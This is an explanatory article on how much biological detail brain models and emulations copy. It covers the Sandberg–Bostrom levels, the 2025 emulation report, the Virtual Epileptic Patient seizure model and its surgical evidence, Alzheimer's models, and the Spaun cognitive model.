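# How much detail a brain emulation needs before consciousness and moral status become questions

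## What a brain model copies, and how levels of detail are defined

A brain model is a set of equations, usually run on a computer, that represents some or all of a nervous system. Neuroscientists use coarse models to study disease and to test ideas about how brains compute. Some researchers also hope to build models complete enough to behave as a particular brain does. Such a model would raise the questions of whether it has experiences and whether its makers could wrong it. The answers may depend on how much of the brain the model copies, and "how much" can mean several things.

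Two cases show how much brain models can differ in detail. The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a personalised model for people whose epilepsy resists drugs and who may need surgery. *Virtual brain twins* describes how the model divides the patient's brain into 162 regions, takes the links between them from MRI scans, and gives each region a small set of equations, the Epileptor, with an adjustable value for how excitable that region is. Whole-brain emulation, which for human brains is still only a proposal, would be far more detailed. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning one particular brain in fine detail, then using the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an emulation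 would have tens of billions of parts at the very least, compared with 162 in the epilepsy model.

### Brains and minds: the basic terms

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. When its inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse (a spike) down a long fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, mostly by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Learning depends on this change, which is called plasticity. Other chemicals, such as dopamine, spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond, which is called neuromodulation.

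A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Some neuroscientists also use the word for a much coarser map of the links between whole brain regions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, found complete synaptic connectomes only for small organisms, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the worm at about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses and the fly at about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Even a perfect connectome leaves much unknown, because the electron microscopes used to make most of these maps record very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily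 a neuron fires.

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the narrower capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or comfort. A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient, for example if it saw colours but nothing ever felt good or bad to it. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas a parked car has no moral status, so kicking it can wrong only its owner.

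### Simulation and emulation

The literature on brain models distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of those outputs.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain's state x(t) changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its inputs, and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each model state is paired with exactly one brain state. Read strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons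 can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences can grow until the model and the brain diverge. But real brains work despite noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, which means the model follows a course the brain might have taken.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored memory, or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different internal mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

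Under this definition, whether a model counts as an emulation depends largely on the "chosen level". Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its memory and processor instructions but ignores the voltages in its circuits, because they make no difference to what the programs do. It is harder to determine what, if anything, can be ignored in the brain. By this definition alone, a model that correctly reproduced how brain regions drive one another would count as an emulation at the level of regions, even if it contained no neurons.

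### The eleven levels of the 2008 roadmap

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where one participant, John Fiala, introduced a hierarchy of levels that Sandberg and Bostrom then adapted. The levels run from coarse to fine, and from level 4 onward each includes everything in the previous level and adds to it. The table also gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time, with the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power. The first year in each pair is based on trends in supercomputers, and the second on trends in ordinary computers.

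| Level | What it represents | What it leaves out | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | Brain anatomy | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, wired as is typical of the species | Activity inside regions, individual differences | 0.00003 | No estimate | No estimate |
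| 3. Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time | Single spikes and their timing | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 / 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons, changing states of synapses | Currents and ion channels within each neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 / 2068 |
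| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | Proteins and gene expression | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 / 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression levels | How proteins join into complexes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 / 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | Where in the cell the complexes sit | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 / 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations and the cell's internal geometry | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 / 2119 |
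| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | Quantum effects | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 / 2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing on the roadmap's list | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

These 2008 estimates were order-of-magnitude guesses that assumed steady improvement in hardware, and they covered only running a model, not scanning a brain or fitting the model to it. The estimates for level 4 have aged fairly well. Zanichelli and colleagues now put a human-scale simulation at 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is less memory than the 2008 figure and ten times the processing. The price has not matched the optimistic forecast. Schons, the project lead for the 2025 report, describes a test of a basic human-scale model in the report's lay companion, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.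 The test used about 14,000 graphics processors, worth far more than a million dollars, and still ran 120 times slower than real time.

Models nearer the molecular end of the table need far more computing power, but the modeller needs less understanding of what the brain does. To write a model at level 1 or 2, someone has to know what each part of the brain computes. At level 5, the modeller needs to know how membranes and channels behave, plus an enormous inventory of where they all are, and the higher functions should then emerge on their own. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that people could come to know all the brain's parts and interactions without learning how they produce consciousness or intelligence, so building a working copy of a brain would not amount to explaining it.

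The epilepsy model does not match any one level of this scheme. Its equations form a neural mass model, which *Parameter estimation in a whole-brain network model of epilepsy* describes as representing the collective behaviour of a population of neurons, such as its firing rate, rather than individual neurons. Level 3 uses the same method, but the roadmap assumed a hundred million populations at that level and a hundred thousand regions at level 2. The epilepsy model has 162 regions, so it is coarser than either. However, its wiring comes from one patient, while level 2 requires only wiring typical of the species.

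In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole-brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation at some level above the atom. Scale separation means that a system's behaviour at one scale can be predicted without modelling the smaller scales. A laser contains vast numbers of atoms interacting with a field, yet a physicist can predict the growth and decay of its light from large-scale quantities alone. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting the large eddies requires modelling the small ones too. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, if a simple rule for its effect on signals can replace its detailed chemistry. It might also occur where concentrations can replace single molecules.

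An informal poll at the 2007 workshop put the level needed for whole-brain emulation between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. A poll of a small group of invited enthusiasts is weak evidence about brains, but it does show how the term "whole-brain emulation" has usually been used since, which is for a model detailed enough to include at least individual spiking neurons.

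### What would count as success

The roadmap also has a second list, for grading what a project achieves regardless of its level of detail. The list begins with a parts list (criterion 1a), which is an inventory of all the objects of a given size in a brain, with their properties and interactions. Next is a complete scan (1b), a high-resolution three-dimensional image of a whole brain. Combining the two gives a brain database (2). None of these is an emulation yet, because none of them involves running a simulation.

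A functional brain emulation (3) runs and produces a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of slow-wave sleep or waking. A species-generic emulation (4) produces the full range of behaviour and learning capacity of a member of the species. An individual brain emulation (5) resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. If the original was an animal, people who knew it should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

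The last three criteria have no order among them. A social role-fit emulation (6a) can fill a role such as a normal human job, and in the limiting case people who know the original could not tell whether it or the original was answering them. A mind emulation (6b) has the same kind of subjective experiences that the original brain would have had. A personal identity emulation (6c) is correctly described as a continuation of the original person, so someone about to be emulated would have reason to care about the emulation's future as their own.

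Sandberg and Bostrom say they do not know how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also meet 6a to 6c, which they leave mostly unexamined. They say that everything up to and including 6a needs no strong metaphysical assumptions, because it concerns activity and behaviour that an observer could in principle check. Criterion 6b requires assuming multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical materials can produce the same mental state. Someone who rejects that thesis for silicon can accept that an emulation passes every behavioural test and still deny that it feels anything.

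### Seven scales in place of one ladder

The eleven levels form a single ranking, but Zanichelli and colleagues divide biological detail into seven scales, and a real model can rank high on one and low on another. They also define a minimal brain emulation, the least a model must have for them to call it an emulation. The right-hand column gives its requirements as they state them on the report's website.

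| Scale | Least biological | Most biological | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all |
| Cell types | One type | Many types, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
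| Plasticity | None | Connections that grow and disappear | No requirement listed |
| Neuron model | Units that do not spike | Neurons in several compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | No requirement listed |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

A point neuron has no shape. It adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A compartment model splits the cell into segments, each with its own voltage, so the location of an input can affect the cell's response. Cell types have their own scale because modellers depend on neurons falling into types. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that ion channels make every neuron's behaviour in principle unique, and that if this variety had no pattern, modellers could learn nothing about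 one neuron by measuring another.

The threshold for "whole brain" has changed slightly. The report's text of September 2025 requires at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain, while the executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a LessWrong post, requires more than 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Both figures are conventions, and nobody has measured what difference the missing 10 percent would make.

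The gaps in the right-hand column show why ranking models on a single scale of detail is misleading. A model could include every neuron of a fly's brain, correctly wired, with the right cell types firing on the right timescale, but with every synapse frozen at its strength on the day of the scan. It would be a minimal brain emulation by the 2025 definition. But it could not form lasting memories by changing its synapses, so it would presumably fail the roadmap's criterion 4, which requires the full learning capacity of the species. Someone told only that the model "has every neuron" would not know about this limitation. Conversely, a model of a small patch of cortex with detailed plasticity and many-compartment neurons can be far more detailed per cell but leave out nearly the whole brain.

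In his own guide, Schons sets a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It adds full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells, compartment neurons and a virtual body for the brain to control. He offers this as a working definition because no official one exists. The two standards differ so much that readers can learn little from the word "emulation" in a headline unless they know which one the writer meant.

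### Detail, fidelity and size

A model's level of detail depends on the smallest parts it represents separately. Its size is how much of the brain it covers, or how many parts it has. Its fidelity is how closely its activity and behaviour match those of the brain it models. News reports tend to conflate the three, usually by quoting the number of neurons.

The human-scale test on 14,000 processors was very large but biologically simple. Models of some small networks, such as the few neurons that control a lobster's stomach, are at the opposite extreme. Sandberg and Bostrom name them as an exception to the rule that models are far simpler than the systems they represent. A model's size and level of detail don't establish its fidelity, which has to be tested against recordings or behaviour from the real animal. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat fidelity separately, because a model can meet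 every requirement of a minimal brain emulation and still predict badly.

Adding detail to a model can make a good match harder to reach. Each new mechanism adds parameters, and the modeller must estimate any that nobody has measured or adjust them until the output looks right. Recordings of ordinary brain activity often aren't enough to identify the correct settings, because many settings fit the same data. The Allen Institute helped to build a large simulation whose blueprint came from databases of cell types and connections. Such a model can be highly detailed without being a copy of any individual brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", on which the fidelity a model can achieve depends on how fine, complete and updatable the biological measurements are, rather than on neuron count alone.

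Fidelity also depends on what the model is meant to reproduce. The epilepsy model is meant to reproduce how seizures start and spread in one patient, and it may do this well while matching nothing else the patient's brain does.

### Usefulness, consciousness and moral status

There are three separate questions about a brain model: whether it is useful, for instance in planning an operation or testing a theory of memory; whether it is conscious; and whether it has moral status, so that its makers owe it something for its own sake. Answering one does not answer the others. The epilepsy model can help a surgeon whether or not it is conscious, and a copy of a brain too inaccurate to be useful to science might, for all anyone knows, be in pain. Showing that a model is conscious would not by itself show that it has moral status, because philosophers disagree about whether experience alone is enough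 or whether a being must also be able to feel good or bad.

The technical literature is mostly about whether brain models are useful. The 2007 workshop deliberately avoided theory of mind and ethics, and the preface by Zanichelli and colleagues sets aside consciousness, the preservation of personality, and ethical and social considerations. The terms "minimal" and "faithful" therefore describe only how much biology a model contains and how well it predicts. A model could meet both definitions, and whether it has experiences or moral status would still be an open question.

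## Coarse-grained models of brain disease and brain computation

Researchers have been running coarse-grained models of individual patients' brains for about ten years. They build them from scans and recordings that specialist hospitals already make, so there is little doubt that such models can be built. It is harder to show that they are useful. A model can closely reproduce a patient's recordings and still lead a surgeon to operate in the wrong place, or match human scores on a memory test without storing memories the way a brain does.

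Disease modellers mostly use neural mass models. Researchers who study computation often start from a function, such as recognising a digit or choosing an action, and look for an arrangement of neurons that could perform it.

### Building a whole-brain neural mass model

A patch of cortex four centimetres square holds on the order of a hundred million neurons. The electrodes and scanners that hospitals routinely use pick up the combined activity of many neurons at once, so modellers who want to explain those recordings can use a neural mass model, which describes the combined activity directly. The model leaves out anything that depends on which particular neurons in the patch are firing.

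The modeller starts with an ordinary structural MRI scan, which software divides into regions using a standard atlas. The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP), a personalised epilepsy model, has 162 regions, and each cortical region covers about 16 square centimetres on average.

The next step is to estimate the connections between regions using diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves in brain tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace the likely routes of fibre bundles. In *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)*, Wang, Woodman and colleagues trace 15 million such routes per patient, count how many join each pair of regions, and scale the counts so that the largest equals one. The result is a table of connection strengths, written C, with 13,041 distinct pairs for 162 regions. The number of traced routes is only an indirect measure of how strongly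 one region drives another, and diffusion MRI cannot show which way signals travel along a fibre.

Each region then gets its own small set of equations, and the connection table links them. In general form, the activity X of region i changes according to

dXᵢ/dt = f(Xᵢ) + K Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ g(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ))

Here f describes how the region would behave alone, g describes how another region's activity affects it, and K scales the strength of all the connections together. The delay dᵢⱼ is the time a signal takes to travel from j to i, which is the length of the fibres divided by the conduction speed. At 5 metres per second, a 10-centimetre route takes 20 milliseconds. This delay matters for fast brain rhythms, some of which complete a cycle in about the same time.

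The modeller then adds a last layer that converts the simulated activity into the kind of recording a hospital can make. For EEG, each electrode receives a weighted sum of the regions' activity, with nearer regions counting for more. For functional MRI, the layer simulates the slow change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by several seconds. The modeller can then adjust K and the other unknowns until the simulated recordings match real ones as closely as possible. With resting fMRI, the modeller usually tries to match the pattern of correlations between regions. Most of the clinical work described below uses The Virtual Brain, a free software platform that includes all these steps.

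### A seizure in two equations

The full version of the Epileptor, the VEP's model of a single region, has six equations, but two are enough to show how a seizure starts, ends and spreads, and Wang and colleagues use this reduced version when they fit the model to a patient:

dxᵢ/dt = 1 − xᵢ³ − 2xᵢ² − zᵢ + I

dzᵢ/dt = (1/τ₀) [4(xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ) − zᵢ − K Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)]

- xᵢ is the fast activity of region i. Low values mean rest and high values mean seizure.
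- zᵢ is a slow variable that drives the region into and out of seizures.
- x₀,ᵢ is the region's excitability, the number that doctors want to know.
- I is a constant input, set at 3.1.
- τ₀ sets how slowly z changes, and so how long a seizure lasts.
- K and Cᵢⱼ are the overall coupling and the connection strengths, as before.

In a single unconnected region, z changes slowly enough for x to settle where the first equation balances. The equation has a resting state, with x below −1.33, only while z is above about 2.91, and a seizing state, with x above 0, only while z is below 4.1. When z is between those limits, both states are possible, and the region stays in whichever one it is already in.

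If the region's excitability x₀ is −2.2, x and z come to rest at about −1.46 and 2.95. The resting state survives because z is just above the limit of 2.91. If x₀ is raised to −1.6, the second equation pulls z downward for as long as the region is at rest, and z soon falls below 2.91. The resting state then disappears and x jumps to about 0.67, which is the onset of the seizure. While x is high, z climbs. When z reaches 4.1, the seizing state disappears and x drops to −2, which ends the seizure. Then z starts to fall again, so the seizures recur. The tipping point between lasting rest and recurring seizures is an x₀ of −2.062, the value that Wang and colleagues report. They also report an upper limit of −1.025, above which the region stops cycling and settles into a steady state again.

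Coupling works through the same threshold. Rearranging the second equation shows that a region's neighbours effectively change its excitability by (K/4) Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ). For example, a healthy region B might have an x₀ of −2.2 and a neighbour A that is in seizure. At B's tipping point, x is −1.33 in B and, early in the seizure, about 0.67 in A, a difference of 2. If K times the connection strength is 0.5, A raises B's effective excitability by 0.25 to −1.95. This is past the tipping point, so B also begins to seize if A's seizure lasts long enough. If the product is only 0.2, B's effective excitability reaches −2.10 and B does not seize.

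*Brain Modelling as a Service* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of brain region in epilepsy. An epileptogenic zone can start a seizure by itself, a propagation zone can join a seizure but not start one, and a healthy zone does neither. A surgeon wants to remove or disconnect the epileptogenic zone and leave as much of the rest intact as possible.

The coupling term can also hold a region back, because a quiet neighbour with a lower x makes the sum negative. This may explain why, in a simulated operation by Wang and colleagues, stopping one patient's seizures required removing six regions with weaker coupling but only four with strong coupling. The reduced equations contain no delays, but this probably makes little difference, since the coupling acts on the slow variable and seizures take seconds to spread.

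For a real patient, the calculation must run in the opposite direction, from recordings to excitability. Doctors insert thin electrodes deep into the brain (stereo-EEG) and wait for seizures. Wang and colleagues then search for the excitability values that best reproduce how high-frequency power rises and falls at each electrode contact. They use Bayesian inference, starting with a prior guess about each region and updating it with the data. They repeat one version of the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a randomly chosen sensor, to see how much the result depends on any one sensor. Each region gets a score between 0 and 1, and by default a score above 0.5 marks it as epileptogenic.

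### What the surgical records show

About a third of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs, and surgery often fails. *Bifurcations and bursting in the Epileptor* gives surgical success rates between 34 and 74 percent, depending on the patient and the type of epilepsy. These failures are frequently due to surgeons not locating all the tissue that starts the seizures. The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) addresses this problem.

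The main evidence comes from 53 patients at La Timone hospital in Marseille. Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling*, compared the model's epileptogenic regions with those that two expert clinicians had identified. The clinicians had marked 64 percent of the regions the model marked (its precision), and the model found 44 percent of the regions the clinicians marked (its recall). Recall was 54 percent in patients whose MRI scans looked normal, for whom doctors have the least information, and 38 percent in patients with a visible lesion.

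Surgical outcome is a better standard than agreement with experts, because experts are sometimes wrong and a useful model's results would then have to differ from their judgments. Twenty-eight of the 53 patients had surgery, and half of those became free of disabling seizures.

| Measure (averages) | Seizure-free | Not seizure-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the clinicians' regions that surgeons removed | 92% | 67% |
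| Share of the model's regions that surgeons removed | 91% | 55% |
| Model's regions left in place, per patient | 0.36 | 2.36 |
| Of these, regions the clinicians had not marked | 0.07 | 1.64 |
| Model's precision against the clinicians | 77% | 63% |

The fourth row shows that when surgery failed, surgeons had typically left behind one or two regions that only the model had marked, compared with almost none when it succeeded. This difference is statistically significant, but the difference in precision is not (p = 0.09).

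However, another explanation gives the model less credit. Patients whose surgery fails tend to have more widespread epilepsy. The model marked more extra regions in these patients to begin with, and with any method that did so, surgery would also leave more of the marked regions in place. The comparison with clinicians has a related weakness. Makhalova and colleagues fitted the model to the same stereo-EEG recordings that the clinicians had used, so the two agree partly because they relied on the same data.

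Wang and colleagues report a similar contrast in 25 patients who had surgery. On average, 2.8 percent of the regions the model marked lay outside the removed tissue in seizure-free patients, against 40.7 percent in the others. They concede that large operations partly explain the low figure. Surgeons removed 19 regions from one seizure-free patient, and only a very inaccurate model would miss an area that large. Their 53 patients match Makhalova's in number, sex, average age and hospital, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same patients and should not count as independent confirmation.

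Individual cases illustrate the possible benefit. In one woman with left frontal epilepsy, the model marked three regions, and her clinicians marked two of them. Surgeons removed those two, along with tissue in the way, and her seizures became less frequent but did not stop. When Wang and colleagues simulated the same operation, the third region still produced seizures. Makhalova and colleagues describe what appears to be the same patient. They report that later magnetic recordings also pointed near the third region, and that her doctors planned a second operation to include it. In Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, Viktor Jirsa, the neuroscientist who leads the modelling group, describes a patient who was free of seizures five months after a second operation removed a region the model had flagged. Five months is a short follow-up, and successes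 are more likely to be publicized than failures.

Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, ran a more controlled test of whether the personal settings matter. They simulated 53 spontaneous seizures in models of 30 patients and compared them with the real recordings. As a control, they ran 15 simulations that combined one patient's brain model with another patient's epileptogenic regions. The correctly matched models resembled the recordings much more closely (p < 0.0001), but their settings had been fitted to those patients' seizures, so this result is only mildly reassuring. Seizures that doctors had provoked by electrical stimulation were a harder test. The matched models still did better overall, but not at reproducing which electrodes the seizure spread to.

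### The EPINOV trial

EPINOV, a French clinical trial, is designed to test whether surgeons who have the model get better results than those who do not, which none of these comparisons can show. According to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing ceremony of RHU EPINOV project* (2023), the project began in January 2018 with about 5.3 million euros from France's national research agency. The registry entry on trials.co describes a randomised trial with an expected 356 patients. Surgical teams see the VEP results for only one of the two groups, and the main outcome is freedom from seizures. According to Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, patients aged 12 to 65 are eligible, and all of them have stereo-EEG in any case. The trial therefore tests what the model adds to a thorough conventional work-up.

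EPINOV appears to have published no outcome results as of October 2026. EBRAINS, the European research infrastructure that hosts The Virtual Brain, expects the evaluation phase to end by late 2026, with data analysis to follow, according to its report *EPINOV Clinical Trial*. Jirsa presented "first insights" at the EBRAINS summit on 9 December 2025, but the published accounts contain two case studies and no comparison between the groups. He is also EBRAINS's chief science officer, so its optimism about the trial is not independent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), radiologists in Huzhou, China, call personalised models including the VEP "largely investigational" in their September review, *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*.

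The trial may also be too small to detect a modest benefit. Only 28 of the 53 patients in Marseille went on to surgery. If a similar share do so in EPINOV, each group will have fewer than 100 operated patients, and a rise in seizure freedom from 50 to 60 percent could easily go undetected. A null result would rule out a large benefit but not necessarily a smaller, useful one.

### Alzheimer's disease

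Epilepsy suits coarse models unusually well, because a seizure is a large, synchronised event that involves whole regions. Alzheimer's disease is harder to model because the damage begins with proteins and synapses that these models do not represent, so modellers have to add a rule that translates the molecular damage into a change in a region's equations.

In 2019, Stefanovski and colleagues simulated brain activity using data from 33 people: 10 with Alzheimer's disease, 8 with mild cognitive impairment and 15 healthy controls. Brain scans showed how much amyloid beta, a protein that accumulates in the disease, each person had in each region. In the model, more amyloid weakened a region's inhibition and so made it more excitable. The simulated EEG of the Alzheimer's group was slower than that of the other groups, as real EEG is in Alzheimer's patients. The slowing disappeared when the modellers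 spread the amyloid evenly over the brain, so it depended on the uneven distribution. Simulating the effect of memantine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, partly reversed the slowing.

This shows that amyloid acting in this way could slow the EEG, but not that it does so in patients, because the modellers built in the link between amyloid and excitability. Triebkorn and colleagues (2022) tested whether simulated activity helps software sort the same 33 people into the right diagnostic groups. Adding it to the scan data raised a standard accuracy score from about 64 to 74 percent. With so few people, that result needs to be repeated in a larger sample. The simulation used the same scans as its input, so it can only have made information in them easier to use.

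Later work fits models to patients' own EEG. Amato and colleagues (2025) used a model to reproduce EEG recorded from 145 people during a task, ranging from healthy volunteers to patients with mild cognitive impairment. Two of the model's settings represented damaged synapses and lost connections, and the fitted damage was greater in people with worse cognitive decline. This pattern is encouraging, and the sample is reasonably large, but the settings are terms in an equation and were not checked against counts of the participants' synapses.

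### Why a good fit can mislead

The epilepsy example shows how different settings can produce the same recording. Region B began to seize with an x₀ of −2.2 and a strong link to A, but it would also seize with an x₀ of −1.95 and no link. An electrode in B could record much the same seizure in both cases. The difference matters to a surgeon because removing A would cure B only in the first case. Recording several seizures helps distinguish the cases, since an independent B should sometimes seize without A, but patients can't stay in hospital with electrodes in their brains indefinitely.

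Wang and colleagues had this problem with the patient with left frontal epilepsy. For four of the regions that her seizures reached late, the fit returned several separate clusters of plausible values, because different patterns of hidden activity produced nearly the same signals at the electrodes. Geometry can add to the problem. In some cases, Makhalova and colleagues found that a deep region of cortex and a neighbouring structure, such as the insula and the putamen, contributed equally to one sensor, so the model could not distinguish them.

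Prior guesses narrow the options. Wang and colleagues fitted the patient's model with four different guesses and used the results together to rule out one suspect region. This is legitimate, but the final map depends partly on assumptions made before the model was fitted to the seizure data. If the guess comes from the clinicians, the model is also less independent of them.

A related question is whether a model needs the patient's own connectome. *Individual structural connectivity defines propagation networks in partial epilepsy* (2016), a study of 15 patients, argues that models of seizure spread do. For the woman with left frontal epilepsy, Wang and colleagues had to include her connections to recover the two regions that clinicians had also marked. But they compared this with using no connections at all, and a connectome averaged over many people might have done as well. Stefanovski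 and colleagues used such an average in their models of amyloid.

Some evidence suggests that individual wiring adds little. Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) tested in six brain-scan datasets whether a person's structural connections matched their own fMRI correlations better than other people's. In five of the six they did not, mainly because measured wiring varies much less between people than activity does. The test used simple correlations and is weaker evidence about seizures, which can depend on one unusual connection.

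*The role of epidemic spreading in seizure dynamics and epilepsy surgery* models a seizure as spreading from each brain region to its neighbours like an infection. When the researchers pooled data from different patients, the models fitted individual seizures less well but separated patients with good and bad surgical outcomes slightly better. The most likely reason is that the more personalised models overfitted, matching accidental features of one recording. If so, a close fit is a poor guide to which model a surgeon should trust.

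Even a unique, accurate fit would not reveal the mechanism. The slow variable z imitates gradual changes in potassium, oxygen and the cell's energy supply during seizures, but it does not represent any one of them. Dollomaja and colleagues acknowledge that no universal mechanism for seizures is known, that several rival models exist, and that the Epileptor does not produce every known type of seizure. The VEP also uses the same equations for every region, varying only excitability, although real regions differ in cell types and receptors. In the terms introduced earlier, the VEP is closest to an emulation in how regions recruit one another, but it is a simulation of what happens inside them. It can help to choose which tissue to remove, but it cannot suggest which ion channel a drug should block.

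### Spaun, a model built around functions

Unlike the epilepsy model, which only produces seizures, Spaun performs tasks. It receives images through a simulated eye and draws its answers with a simulated arm. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo described it in 2012 in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. Spaun contains 2.5 million spiking point neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain.

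Whether Spaun counts as coarse depends on the scale. Its smallest parts are neurons, which are much finer than regions, but its overall organisation is that of a coarse model. Eliasmith's group decided what each module should compute, named the modules after brain areas with similar roles, and then calculated the connections that would make the neurons compute it, instead of mapping them from a brain.

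In Spaun, a group of neurons represents a list of numbers, and each neuron fires most for its own preferred combination. Anyone who knows those preferences can recover the numbers from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. With different weights, the designer can compute a function of the numbers and pass the result to the next group. To store the list "3, 7", Spaun combines the code for "3" with a code for "first position", does the same for "7" and "second position", and adds the results. To retrieve an item, it reverses this process and gets a noisy copy, which another module compares with stored digits. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, controls which information goes where at each moment.

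Spaun performs eight tasks without any change to its structure between them, and a visual cue tells it which to do:

- copying the style of a handwritten digit
- recognising digits
- learning which of several choices brings a reward
- recalling a list
- counting
- answering questions about a list
- completing a pattern after a few examples
- solving puzzles similar to an intelligence test

Its scores are close to people's on several of these. It recognises about 94 percent of handwritten digits, against about 98 percent for people. On the subset of intelligence-test puzzles that it can attempt, its adjusted score is 88 percent, against a human average of 89. Its errors and timing are more informative than its scores. Like people, it remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It takes about 419 milliseconds to count each step silently, within the human range of 344 ±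 135, and its timing becomes more variable as it counts further. These patterns in its errors and timing emerge from the noise and time constants of the neurons, and Eliasmith and colleagues did not build them in task by task. This gives some reason to think the model resembles the brain in its design as well as its results.

The resemblance has limits. Spaun handles only digits and a few symbols. Its designers built in its abilities, apart from what it learns in the reward task, and it cannot learn a ninth task by practice. Other arrangements of neurons might reproduce the same human data, for the same reason that several excitability maps can reproduce one seizure.

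In *BioSpaun* (2016), a later version of the model, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo replaced some of the point neurons with detailed compartment neurons. The model recognised digits, remembered lists and counted no worse than before. These tasks did not need the extra detail, but it allowed the team to simulate a drug that blocks sodium channels and observe the resulting change in behaviour. The point-neuron version could not represent such a drug. Choo's *Spaun 2.0* (2018) has about 6.6 million neurons and can follow instructions for tasks that its designer did not specify individually, although it assembles them from operations that he built in.

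### Established, promising and unproven uses

Coarse models are well-established research tools. They can show whether a proposed cause is sufficient to produce an effect, as the amyloid models did for slow EEG and Spaun did for a range of simple cognitive tasks. They also provide test cases with known answers. Dollomaja and colleagues know exactly where the epileptogenic zone is in each of their 30 virtual patients, which nobody can know for a living patient. They have released the data so that others can check whether their methods find the zone.

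Planning epilepsy surgery is the most promising clinical use. The regions that surgeons left behind in failed operations provide some evidence for the model, which can also estimate the excitability of tissue that no electrode reached. However, 25 of the 84 regions that only the model marked had no electrode in them, and the model's findings there are the hardest to verify. Whether the model makes more patients seizure-free will remain unproven until results from the EPINOV trial are available. Even if those results are good, hospitals would not get the software immediately, because VB-Tech, the company developing the commercial version, would have to validate that version separately.

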